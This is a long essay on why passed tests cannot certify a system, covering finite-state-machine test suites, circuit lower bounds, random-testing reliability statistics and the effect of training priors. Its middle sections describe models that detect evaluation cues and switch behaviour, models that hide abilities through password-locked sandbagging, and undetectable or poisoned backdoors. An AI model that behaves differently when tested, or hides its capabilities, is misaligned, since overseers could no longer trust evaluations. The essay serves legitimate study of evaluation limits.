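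For the turnstile, the state cover is the empty sequence and c. The distinguishing set needs only p, because a push produces "locked" in one state and "free" in the other. If the tester allows for no extra states, the recipe gives p, cp, pp, ccp and cpp. The tester can drop the first two because longer tests begin with them, leaving pp, ccp and cpp.

| Test | Correct response | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
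| pp | "locked", "locked" | pushing a locked bar leaves it locked |
| ccp | none, none, "free" | a second coin leaves the bar unlocked |
| cpp | none, "free", "locked" | one coin unlocks the bar, and passing through relocks it |

A turnstile that passes the three tests must have at least two states, because it responds differently to a push before and after the first coin. If it has at most two, these are its only states, and a single push shows which one it was in. The tests then check the output and destination of all four transitions in the specification. Every step of a longer sequence starts in one of these two states, so the three tests, with eight inputs in total, certify that the turnstile responds correctly to all of the infinitely many possible input sequences.

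Now suppose the turnstile has three states: locked, unlocked after one coin, and unlocked after two. A third coin locks it again. In both unlocked states, a push correctly gets the response "free" and relocks the bar. This turnstile passes all three tests because none of them contains three coins, but it fails on cccp, where the customer has paid three times and can't get through. The tester wrongly assumed that only one state gives the response "free".

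(Bonifacio and Moura's formula would have put the limit higher. In this suite, pp becomes cpp when a coin is inserted, so the shortest test that can't be extended is one of the two with three inputs, and the formula gives (3 + 1) × 2 = 8 states. It guarantees that some faulty machine of that size passes, but a smaller one may pass too.)

To allow for one extra state, the tester inserts up to two arbitrary inputs instead of one. This works because if a set of sequences doesn't yet reach every state of a machine, extending them by one more input must reach at least one new state. With at most k extra states, k more inputs are enough to reach them all. After removing redundant tests, the suite for a three-state turnstile is pcp, ppp, cccp, ccpp, cpcp and cppp, and cccp exposes the fault. But a turnstile that relocks on the fourth coin has four states and passes all six tests. However many extra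 states the tester allows for, a turnstile of this kind with one more state passes the resulting suite.

### The cost of extra states

The turnstile suite has 3 × 2^k tests for k extra states, so allowing for 30 extra states takes more than three billion tests. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2021) reports figures for a slightly simplified version of a real aircraft controller, which switches the "fasten seat belt" and "return to seat" signs on and off according to a cockpit switch, the cabin pressure, the altitude and one further condition. The controller's specification has 24 states and nine inputs. Huang and Peleska used the H-method, which is newer than the W-method, is also m-complete and usually needs fewer tests.

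| Extra states allowed | Turnstile | Aircraft signs, all behaviour | Aircraft signs, response to lost cabin pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 518 | 193 |
| 1 | 6 | 4,069 | 1,737 |
| 2 | 12 | 35,325 | 15,633 |

Just generating the suite for two extra states took over two hours on a desktop computer. The last column covers only the safety requirement that whenever the cabin loses pressure, the seat-belt sign must come on and the return-to-seat sign must go off. Certifying it takes less than half as many tests, but the number still rises ninefold with each extra state.

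More efficient methods can reduce these numbers but can't avoid exponential growth. Edward Moore's 1956 example of combination-lock machines shows why. Such a machine behaves correctly until it receives one particular sequence of r inputs, and it needs only about r extra states to recognise that sequence. With two possible inputs there are 2^r sequences, and the tester has to try them all.

Vaandrager and Melse find the long interest in m-complete suites "somewhat surprising", since a black-box tester typically has no sensible way to bound the number of states by a small m. Each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. One unnecessary variable of this kind could give the aircraft controller 48 states instead of 24. At the growth rate in the table, a complete suite covering up to 48 states would have more than 10^25 tests.

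### Limiting distance instead of number

In 1964 Frederick Hennie had already called for further work to make such testing practical when the number of states might increase appreciably. Vaandrager and Melse address this by limiting how far the extra states can be from those reached by A, a state cover of the specification. Their fault domain contains every machine whose states can all be reached by a sequence from A followed by at most k further inputs, and every machine in which two different sequences from A lead to equivalent states. A suite that is complete for this domain is called *k-A-complete*, and under mild conditions it is also m-complete for m = |A| + k, where |A| is the number of sequences in A.

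These domains can contain very large machines, since the maximum number of reachable states grows exponentially with k. For the turnstile, they include machines with five reachable states rather than three when k = 1, and up to 3,071 rather than 12 when k = 10. Vaandrager and Melse give the example of a model of an internet server program with 55 states and 13 inputs, for which the domain with k = 2 includes machines with up to 9,309 states.

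Vaandrager and Melse prove that the W-method's suites are already k-A-complete if the state cover has no redundant sequences. Testers who have used the method for decades have therefore been ruling out many more machines than they knew, without running extra tests. Some methods that use fewer tests don't have this advantage. The SPYH-method, for example, needs only five tests for turnstiles with up to three states: cccp, ccpp, cppp, pcpcp and ppp. But they found a faulty five-state turnstile within the k = 1 domain that passes all five and fails on cpcp, which is one of the W-method's six tests.

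The new domain still depends on an assumption about the implementation. A turnstile that relocks on the hundredth coin has only 100 states, but they form a chain whose last state is 98 coins beyond the first unlocked state. A suite that covered this distance would have about 10^30 tests, although a tester who suspected this particular fault could expose it with one test of 100 coins and a push. Limiting distance suits programs whose faults show up soon after a familiar situation, but not counters that overflow or memory that slowly fills up.

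Vaandrager and Melse leave open the empirical question of whether real faults usually lie close to familiar states. They cite experiments in which Felix Hübner and colleagues deliberately introduced bugs into a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test suites from the W-method and a close relative detected significantly more of the bugs than conventional random testing did, even when the faulty program lay outside the fault domain. This is a good reason to use such suites, but they cannot certify programs outside that domain.

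*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the W-method beyond deterministic machines. One example is a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states and accepts a word if at least one of its possible runs does. This one accepts words of a's and b's in which the third letter from the end is an a. It has four states and a test suite of 24 words, whereas the equivalent deterministic machine has eight states. As the required a moves further from the end, this suite grows only with the square of the distance, while the suite for the deterministic version grows exponentially. However, the two suites are complete for different fault domains. The smaller one covers nondeterministic machines, but the only deterministic machines it covers have at most four states.

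Their theory also applies to probabilistic machines, but it assumes that a test reveals the exact probability of each output. In practice, a tester can usually only estimate this probability by running the same test many times, so the result of each test is statistical instead of a yes or no.

### What could justify a bound

Tests alone can't establish an upper bound on the number of states in a machine, so the bound has to come from some other knowledge of the system. If a machine responds to the same input in two different ways, it has at least two states, and further tests may show that it has more. But no test result can show that it has no others, since a larger machine could have given the same responses.

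A device with b bits of memory has at most 2^b states, so a small controller with two kilobytes has at most 2^16,384. This bound is easy to justify and nearly useless, because nobody could run a complete test suite for that many states, although one exists in theory.

Chow's method tested designs before anyone had turned them into programs. The tester had a possibly faulty design and a specification in ordinary prose, so the unknown machine was the correct design, the reverse of the usual arrangement, and m was an upper bound on its number of states. Chow wrote that "human judgment" had to supply this estimate, usually based on the design being tested. His example was a program that prints the comments in a text, each of which starts with /* and ends with */. The design had four states, and he guessed that a correct one would need no more.

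In that example the guess is easy to defend. The program has to track whether it is inside a comment and whether the last character might be the first half of a marker, which makes four combinations. Someone who understands a small task can often work out how much a correct program must store. But a tester of a finished product needs to know how much a faulty program might store, which is much harder to work out. Chow also assumed that no counters or control variables influenced the order of operations, an assumption that fails for a turnstile that counts coins.

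The program's own code is a more dependable source. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2026) covers machines in which a single input can take infinitely many values, for example when it can be any whole number. Each transition has a condition on the input and a formula for the output. The tester needs finite lists of the possible conditions and formulas, and a bound on the number of states. The method uses the lists to select a finite set of representative inputs. For any two conditions that the same input can meet, the set must include an input that meets both. If two formulas give different outputs for any of the inputs that meet both conditions, the set must include one of those inputs.

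In Huang and Peleska's example, the conditions are whether x is positive, whether it is even, and whether it lies strictly between −10 and 10. The output is 0, x, x², 2x or x + 1. The four inputs −11, −2, 7 and 14 are enough. The input 2 would be a poor choice, because squaring and doubling both give 4. Huang and Peleska prove that if two machines built from these conditions and outputs agree on every sequence of representative inputs, they agree on every sequence of whole numbers. A method such as Vasilevskii and Chow's then reduces the sequences of representative inputs to a finite test suite.

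If the program also contained a special case for x = 1,000, it could pass every test and still be wrong. Huang and Peleska suggest that a tester without a model could get the conditions, the formulas and the bound on states from static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. This requires access to the code, and the tests certify the program only if the analysis has found every condition.

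A tester who isn't certain of the bound can still calculate how much passing the suite raises the probability that a system is correct. Suppose that, before testing, a turnstile is 50% likely to be correct, 45% likely to be faulty with at most two states, and 5% likely to be faulty with more. Passing the three tests rules out the 45%. In the worst case it rules out none of the 5%, and the probability that the turnstile is correct rises to 0.50 / 0.55, or about 91%. Passing the six-test suite could raise it further, because that also rules out every faulty turnstile with three states.

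## Proofs that passed tests leave failures possible

If a system could compute anything, passed tests are no evidence of how it will behave on untested inputs. Researchers showed in 2026 that much the same is true of far more restricted systems, including very simple circuits, and in some cases worked out how many tests would be too few.

### Counting the failures of a small circuit

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) treat testing as an inference problem. The model is a fixed black box. A task consists of a way of drawing inputs and a judge that scores each output, and a *capability* is a summary of the model's scores over a whole family of tasks. The tester knows this family in advance, may choose each query based on earlier answers, and may query inputs outside the family. To succeed, the tester must estimate the capability closely enough, with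 high enough probability, for every model in a given class.

Their negative result is about Boolean circuits, which combine simple logic gates to turn n input bits into one output bit. Let an output of 1 mean that the circuit fails on that input, and let C be the number of inputs on which it fails. The class contains every circuit up to a certain size, which need only be a constant times n. For large enough n, the theorem states that if

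T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2),

then no tester who makes at most T queries can estimate C to within M, with a probability of at least 2/3, for every circuit in the class.

The proof uses an opponent who tosses a coin. On heads, the opponent supplies a circuit that never fails. On tails, the opponent supplies a circuit that fails on a run of W = 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, ordered as binary numbers, and picks the start of the run at random.

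1. Take a tester who follows a fixed plan. As long as every answer is 0, the plan always leads to the same T inputs. The chance that any of them falls in the hidden run is at most about TW/2^n, and the theorem's condition keeps this to a quarter.
2. So at least three quarters of the time, the faulty circuit gives exactly the same answers as the perfect one, and the tester must report the same estimate for both.
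3. The true counts are 0 and 2M + 1, and no number is within M of both. If the estimate suits the perfect circuit, it is wrong with probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If it doesn't, it is wrong whenever the coin lands heads. Both figures exceed the permitted 1/3.
4. A tester who makes random choices is in effect picking one of many fixed plans, and so does no better on average. For any such tester there must therefore be at least one circuit on which the estimate is wrong too often.
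5. The faulty circuits are small enough to belong to the class. Each only has to check whether its input lies between two fixed numbers, which takes a number of gates proportional to n.

About 1.6 × 10^23 queries are not enough to certify that a circuit with 100 input bits has at most a million failures. A tester making a billion queries a second would need five million years to run that many. If no failures are tolerated, even testing a quarter of all possible inputs is not enough.

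The last step of the proof implies, surprisingly, that simple faults can be as hard to find as complicated ones. About 100 bits can record where the hidden run starts, yet the tester can make vastly more than 100 queries without finding the run. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved any.

The theorem is less discouraging about failure rates. If all inputs are equally likely, two million failures among 2^100 inputs is a rate of about 1.6 × 10^-24. If p is the share of inputs in the hidden run, the theorem rules out success with 1/(4p) queries or fewer. A tester who drew about 1.1/p inputs at random would hit the run two times in three. So for a tester who knows only the circuit's size, choosing inputs cleverly can't save much more than three quarters of the queries that random sampling needs.

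### Average performance in several environments

Wu and colleagues also prove a positive result about averages. Suppose people use a translation program on news reports, contracts and medical notes. Each of these is an environment with its own distribution of inputs. The tester gives every output a loss between 0 and 1 and wants to estimate the average loss in all m environments to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

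Testing each environment separately takes on the order of m log(m/δ)/ε² tests. If the environments share no inputs, the tester can't manage with far fewer, because Wu and colleagues prove that at least on the order of m/ε² are necessary. But if the environments overlap, the tester can use one set of tests for all of them, drawing the inputs from a single distribution q. To estimate the average loss in environment i, the tester multiplies the loss on each input z by p_i(z)/q(z), which gives more weight to inputs that are more common in that environment than in the tests.

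This gives the right answer on average, but it can be noisy, because a few inputs with large weights may dominate the estimate. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the weights stray from 1:

χ²(p‖q) = the average of (p(z)/q(z) − 1)² over inputs z drawn from q.

The *chi-squared radius* V of a set of environments is this divergence for the worst-covered environment, once the tester has chosen the best possible q:

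V = min over q of max over i of χ²(p_i‖q).

The number of tests that suffices is then on the order of (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε².

Suppose each of 1,000 environments uses a different half of the inputs, and all inputs in that half are equally likely. If the tester draws from all inputs equally, every weight is 0 or 2. Its squared distance from 1 is always 1, so V is at most 1, and the factor of 1,000 for separate testing falls to 2. If the environments shared no inputs, the best q would draw from each environment equally often. The weights would be 0 or 1,000 and V would be 999, so the tester would save nothing compared with separate testing.

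Some dependence on V is unavoidable for tests in which no input is vastly rarer than it is in one of the environments. Whether it is unavoidable for all tests is still an open question.

This result assumes nothing about how the model works. It would apply to a circuit with a hidden run of failures, because failures that rare hardly change an average unless one environment concentrates on them. But the tester must know every environment and be able to draw inputs that cover it, which is difficult if one environment is ordinary use, where nothing suggests that the model is being tested.

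### Systems that can recognise a test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about systems with evaluation awareness. He describes a system by its *policy*, which gives the probability of each response, given the interaction so far and a signal z. The signal can be any cue that is correlated with being tested. He makes three assumptions:

- The evaluation can observe only a finite set of interactions.
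- The possible policies include some that depend on z.
- At least two possible policies agree on every interaction the evaluation can produce, but differ on others.

Therefore, no test within that evaluation can distinguish those two policies. A pass shows only that the system follows one of a class of policies that the evaluation cannot tell apart, some of which may behave badly on inputs outside it.

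The probability of any transcript is a product of factors, some for the tester's inputs and some for the system's responses. All the factors are the same under both policies, so every transcript is equally likely under both, and no method of analysing the transcripts can tell the policies apart better than chance. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the factors they add are also equal.

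The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from its third assumption, that there is an alternative the evaluation can't reach. In terms of the earlier ceiling on the universal claim, the theorem assumes that U, the set of faulty alternatives that pass every test, is not empty, but it doesn't establish how probable U is.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between testing and use. Let I be the mutual information between what the system observes and whether it is being tested. I is zero if tests look exactly like ordinary use, and it grows as the two become easier to tell apart. If testing and use are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any given behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2I). When I is 0.005, for example, the difference is at most 0.1. This bound guarantees a difference below one in a billion only if I is less than 5 ×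 10^-19. Making tests more realistic can therefore give assurance about common failures long before it does so for very rare ones.

He illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to reach a goal on a grid without touching lava. In the tests, visible guardrails always surround the safe route, but in use they are present only half the time. He compared an agent that always avoids the lava with one that takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

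Santos-Grueiro wrote those agents' rules by hand, so he also trained a language model to switch its behaviour. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, on about 1,500 examples to output a label meaning "refuse" when a preamble announced an evaluation and a label meaning "comply" when it announced deployment. The model gave the correct label every time on new prompts with the same preambles. When he reworded the preambles but kept their meaning, it was correct in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It produced neither label in two thirds of the cases, and 959 of the 960 labels it did produce were "refuse".

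The experiment shows that a little ordinary fine-tuning can make a model's output depend on a test cue if the examples explicitly require it. The labels only stand in for real behaviour, and the experiment doesn't measure how often models learn this dependence when nobody intends it. The switch also seems to have depended on the exact wording of the preambles. A tester who varied the wording would have noticed something odd, but would almost never have seen the model "comply".

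*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) quantifies the possible error. Suppose a trigger appears in each test with probability ε and in a fraction δ of real uses, and adds a loss of L whenever it appears. If a tester draws m tests and mε stays below a fixed constant, any estimate of the average loss in use can be wrong by at least 5δL/24. For example, suppose the trigger has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each of 1,000 tests, but appears in 10% of real uses and causes a failure each time. The estimated failure rate can then be wrong by about two percentage points. That error is serious even for a claim about a rate, and it arises because the tests were not drawn from real use.

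### Why tests cannot put a ceiling on ability

Developers sometimes want to show that a model can't do something, such as help someone build a weapon. This is also a universal claim, because it means that no input will get the model to do it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that a model's behaviour can show that it has at least a certain level of ability, but can't rule out greater ability unless the model cooperates.

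His theory starts with how each agent, including the evaluator, sorts inputs into groups whose members it can't tell apart. These groups form the agent's *partition*. The theory's one axiom is that an agent's output depends on the input only through the group it falls into, so an agent that can't tell two inputs apart must answer both in the same way. If no single answer is acceptable for both, the agent will fail at least one of them, and an evaluator who tries both will see the failure. But an agent that draws every distinction the evaluator draws and more can ignore the extra ones and behave exactly like a less discerning agent.

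In Mahran's example, the inputs are 20 worked solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The judge reads only the final answer. In what Mahran calls the *echo test*, the judge sends a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to it. Four examinees take the test:

| What the examinee can tell apart | What it replies | Result |
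|---|---|---|
| Answers and quality of reasoning | a valid solution with the same answer | passes all 20 |
| Answers only | a valid solution with the same answer | passes all 20 |
| Answers only, but misreads 8 as 3 | the same reply for both | fails on 3 or 8 |
| Answers and reasoning, but misreads 8 as 3 | the same reply for both | fails on 3 or 8 |

A pass shows that the examinee can tell the ten answers apart, but not whether the examinee can also judge the reasoning. Mahran proves that no other test this judge could grade would certify more about the distinctions an examinee draws.

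Adding a second judge who reads the reasoning helps only if the examinee is cooperative, meaning that it passes whenever it can. The first examinee in the table could then prove that it reads the reasoning. But it could also hide this by continuing to return valid solutions, and it would then fail on exactly the same inputs as the second examinee, which really can't tell the difference. Anyone who infers from a model's failures that it lacks an ability therefore has to assume, or show by other means, that the model passes whenever it can.

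The lower bound in Mahran's theory applies to the distinctions an examinee draws, not to its competence, since a program that copies its input passes every echo test. The evaluator also has to try every input to be sure of this bound, which is rarely feasible. The theory gives no upper bound because, as Mahran proves, some way of responding would hide the ability. He leaves open whether a particular model could compute that response or would ever learn to. Models can learn approximate versions, as in experiments he cites where researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password.

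### Whether training makes the bad cases unlikely

All these proofs rely on the existence of some function or policy that passes the tests and fails elsewhere. An obvious reply is that training doesn't pick functions arbitrarily. Perhaps it produces only a small part of the class, and no functions in that part pass the tests but fail elsewhere.

There is good evidence that neural networks favour simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises work by Pérez and colleagues, who found that many different settings of a network's weights produce the same function. When the weights are chosen at random, a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with the length of its description. Training seems to preserve this preference. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which networks that could classify examples by either of two features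 relied on the simpler one, even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping the weights small, a standard training technique, strongly favours functions that a short program can compute.

On this view, "always behave well" is more probable than "behave well except on these inputs" because the exception makes the description longer. If the difference is large enough, P(U) will be small and passed tests could justify high confidence in the universal claim.

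But the advantage may be smaller than it looks, because there are so many possible exceptions. Suppose that every extra bit of description halves a function's probability, and consider the hidden runs of a fixed length in a 100-bit input space. Specifying where a run starts takes about 100 bits, which makes each faulty function about 2^100 times less likely than the perfect one. But there are also about 2^100 places where a run could start, so the two factors cancel. This leaves only the bits needed to specify that there is an exception at all. If that takes c bits, the faulty functions together are 2^-c times as likely as the perfect one. The probability of the universal claim would then be capped at about 99.9% for c = 10, but only 89% for c = 3.

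Nobody has measured c for a large language model. Its value also depends on what counts as a short description, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* acknowledges that the choice of programming language is the main limitation of the underlying theory of simplicity. If a model already represents whether a prompt looks like a test, a rule that uses that information might need very few extra bits.

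A second difficulty is that correct behaviour may not be simple. There is no short description of how a chatbot should behave in every conversation. A shortcut that gives acceptable answers in all the cases the developers checked could well be simpler, and the bias towards simplicity would then favour the faulty function. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compressing data, where a more complex model is worthwhile only if it predicts the data well enough to make up for its length. They predicted that networks would first rely on simple but misleading shortcuts and move to more complex features only when they had enough data, and experiments on a partly synthetic benchmark supported this. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) also attributes such shortcut learning to the preference for simplicity.

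Santos-Grueiro argues that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem in practice, because standard fine-tuning in his experiment readily produced a policy that depended on the test cue. This conclusion goes further than his evidence, because his training examples directly rewarded that dependence. The experiment shows that the preference doesn't prevent a model from learning an exception that is rewarded in training, but it didn't test whether a model would learn one without that reward.

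### Backdoors that no query can find

Researchers already knew that, in some networks, no practical amount of black-box testing can reveal a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest provider. For a fee, the provider could tell applicants how to guarantee approval by making a small change to their application, such as altering a few digits of the requested amount.

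Their method uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check one. The provider adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker determines the output. Assuming that *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient tester without the key can find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if the tester can read the altered classifier's code.

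The hidden run of failures was hard to find because it was small. Here, every input has a trigger close to it, but finding one would require breaking the signature scheme. For certain simple networks with randomly chosen features, Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to make a backdoor undetectable even to someone with full access to the weights and training data. The provider only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training.

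These constructions need an attacker who can alter the network or its random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence only the labels of the training examples can't create the same kind of backdoor. A training procedure that produces a network that recognises triggers has learned the trigger rule from labelled examples, so an attacker can't use this method to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

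Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker used one of two secret rules to decide which lists were triggers. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied the 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models recognised new triggers for the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy. For the hard rule, their accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

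This gives the reply some support, because it shows that a common form of training can't produce some of the functions that are hardest to test. But a trigger, such as a single rare phrase, can be easy to learn and still be very unlikely to come up in a test. The models trained on the hard rule also classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many individual triggers without learning the rule. Kaneko's method for recovering a trigger rule requires labelled examples of triggers and access to the model's weights, and a black-box tester whose tests have all passed has neither.

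### What the reply would have to show

Finite testing can be enough when we know what kind of function a system computes. If it is known to compute a parity function, for example, a few random tests are enough, because every incorrect parity function fails on half of all inputs. A similar argument about a trained network would have to show that the network computes a function from a known, restricted class, and that every incorrect function in that class fails on a large share of inputs.

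Testers would first need to establish which functions the training procedure can produce from its data, or at least how likely the different kinds are. They would then need to show that nearly all of the functions that break the specification, measured by probability rather than number, do so on a substantial share of the inputs testers can draw. If that share were at least one in 1,000, for example, a faulty network would have less than a 1% chance of passing 4,700 independent random tests. Probability is the right measure because the total probability of faulty functions that tests can't reach limits how much confidence passing tests can give.

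According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), classical learning theory defined simplicity for whole classes of models and proved that it leads to successful generalisation. Newer explanations of why neural networks work define simplicity for individual models, but have no corresponding proof. Even with such a proof, a network could still fail on a run of inputs that the tests missed, because good generalisation normally means only a low average error.

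Experiments could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers could train many networks on input spaces small enough to check exhaustively, then count how often a network that passes a random sample still fails somewhere, and on how many inputs. To apply the results to a large language model, they would have to argue that it resembles the small networks in the relevant ways. They would also have to check its training data for examples that reward different behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, because these could teach the model the kind of exception that a preference for simplicity would otherwise discourage.

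## What a run of random tests without failure shows

A tester who knows nothing about how a system works can still support a claim about its failure rate by drawing the test inputs at random. Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and the tester draws n inputs independently with the same frequencies as in use. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so the system passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. For a given n, this probability depends only on p, even if the failures follow a pattern that nobody has imagined. The argument therefore does not need a bounded set of alternatives, as a complete test suite for a turnstile does.

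### The rule of three

A long run of passes counts against high failure rates. To find which rates it counts against, the tester looks for the value of p at which n passes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n this bound is close to 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 3,000 passes the bound is 0.000998, just under one in 1,000. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the tester replaces the 3 with 4.6. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

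How low the failure rate needs to be depends on how much people use the system. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day. The last column of this table assumes one billion a day.

| Failure rate | Passes needed for 95% confidence that the rate is lower | Failures a day at this rate |
|---|---|---|
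| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10^9 | 3 billion | 1 |

A model that handles a billion inputs a day could pass 3,000 tests and still fail nearly a million times a day, without the tests giving much reason to doubt it. Even a one-in-a-million failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a day.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means, in the classical sense, that if the rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a company has 1,000 programs, of which 990 fail on one input in 1,000 and ten never fail. About 49 of the faulty programs will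 pass 3,000 random tests by luck, and so will all ten of the good ones. For each program that passes, the tests give 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 1,000, yet 83% of these programs are faulty.

### Why very low rates are out of reach

The airliner requirement of 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour comes from a simple calculation. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, imagines 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10^7 hours in total. If each of ten subsystems can fail catastrophically in ten ways, and none of these hundred failures should happen in the life of the fleet, each can occur at a rate of at most about 10^-9 per hour.

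Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long testing would take for a similar requirement, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. At that rate the average time to failure is about 10^10 hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli add that a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate, and that testers of expensive fault-tolerant systems can rarely afford more than ten copies. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take about 342 years of running all 10,000 copies without a single failure.

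Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. They extended the trend to a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, generously assuming that the program handled only one input a minute. Testers would have to remove seventeen bugs, and finding the last one would take about 22 billion tests. Those tests would take 42 years even at a thousand times the program's normal speed.

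Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. Suppose each version fails on one execution in a million. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in 10^12 executions. At one execution a second, the system's failure probability is then about 10^-8 per hour. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, this probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Testers can't establish independence by experiment, because they would have to measure how often two versions fail together, and that rate is as small as the system failure rate they were trying to avoid measuring. Rushby reports that both experiments and theory show correlated failures are too common to ignore.

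Rushby considers random testing feasible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000, and notes that engineers have used it to assess a protection system for a nuclear reactor. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, because what is feasible depends on the system and the tester's budget. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the judge of the outputs are trustworthy.

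### What a period without failure predicts

People who rely on a system usually want to know whether it will keep working, which is a slightly different question from how low its failure rate is. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini answer it with Bayes' theorem. They suppose that failures occur at an unknown but constant average rate λ per hour, and describe the observer's beliefs about λ before testing by a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

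R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

An observer with no useful prior beliefs can treat all values of λ as equally likely, which means setting a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t). For this observer, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a one in 11 chance of running for another 10,000. To predict an even chance of surviving 10^9 hours, the observer would need to have watched the system run for 10^9 hours without failure.

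Much the same is true if we count tests instead of hours. If every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing, a system that has passed 3,000 random tests has about an even chance of passing all of the next 3,000. A service that receives a billion queries a day receives 3,000 in about a quarter of a second.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million. One prior that would work has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, but an observer with that prior already gives the system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test begins. The test raises this to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior. Such a prior may be reasonable, but it needs support from other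 evidence.

### Taking the least favourable prior

An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. Choosing a convenient curve such as the gamma adds many details that the assessor has no evidence for, and these can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor makes only the few statements about the failure rate that they can defend, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

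Zhao and colleagues apply the method to autonomous vehicles. Suppose the claim is that a vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers in the United States in 2013, whose rate of fatal events, p, was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The developers aimed for a rate, ε, 100 times lower. Based on verification of the vehicle's safety systems and similar evidence, the assessor is 90% sure that the developers reached ε, and makes no claim about how the remaining 10% of probability is distributed.

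The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the developers' goal. It puts the other 10% just above p, because a vehicle that only just breaks the claim is the hardest kind to expose. If θ is the assessor's prior confidence in the goal, here 0.9, then after n miles without a fatality the probability that the claim is true is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n).

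Being 95% confident in the claim means having odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. An assessor who is 90% sure of the claim before testing starts with odds of 9 to 1. Those odds need to grow by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without failure. An assessor who is only 10% sure starts with odds of 1 to 9, which need to grow by a factor of 171, and that takes 476 million miles. The classical calculation uses no prior and requires 275 million miles, which is between the two.

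A less demanding claim requires a manageable number of tests. To claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, an assessor who is 90% sure that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000 needs about 830 passes by the same formula, instead of 2,995.

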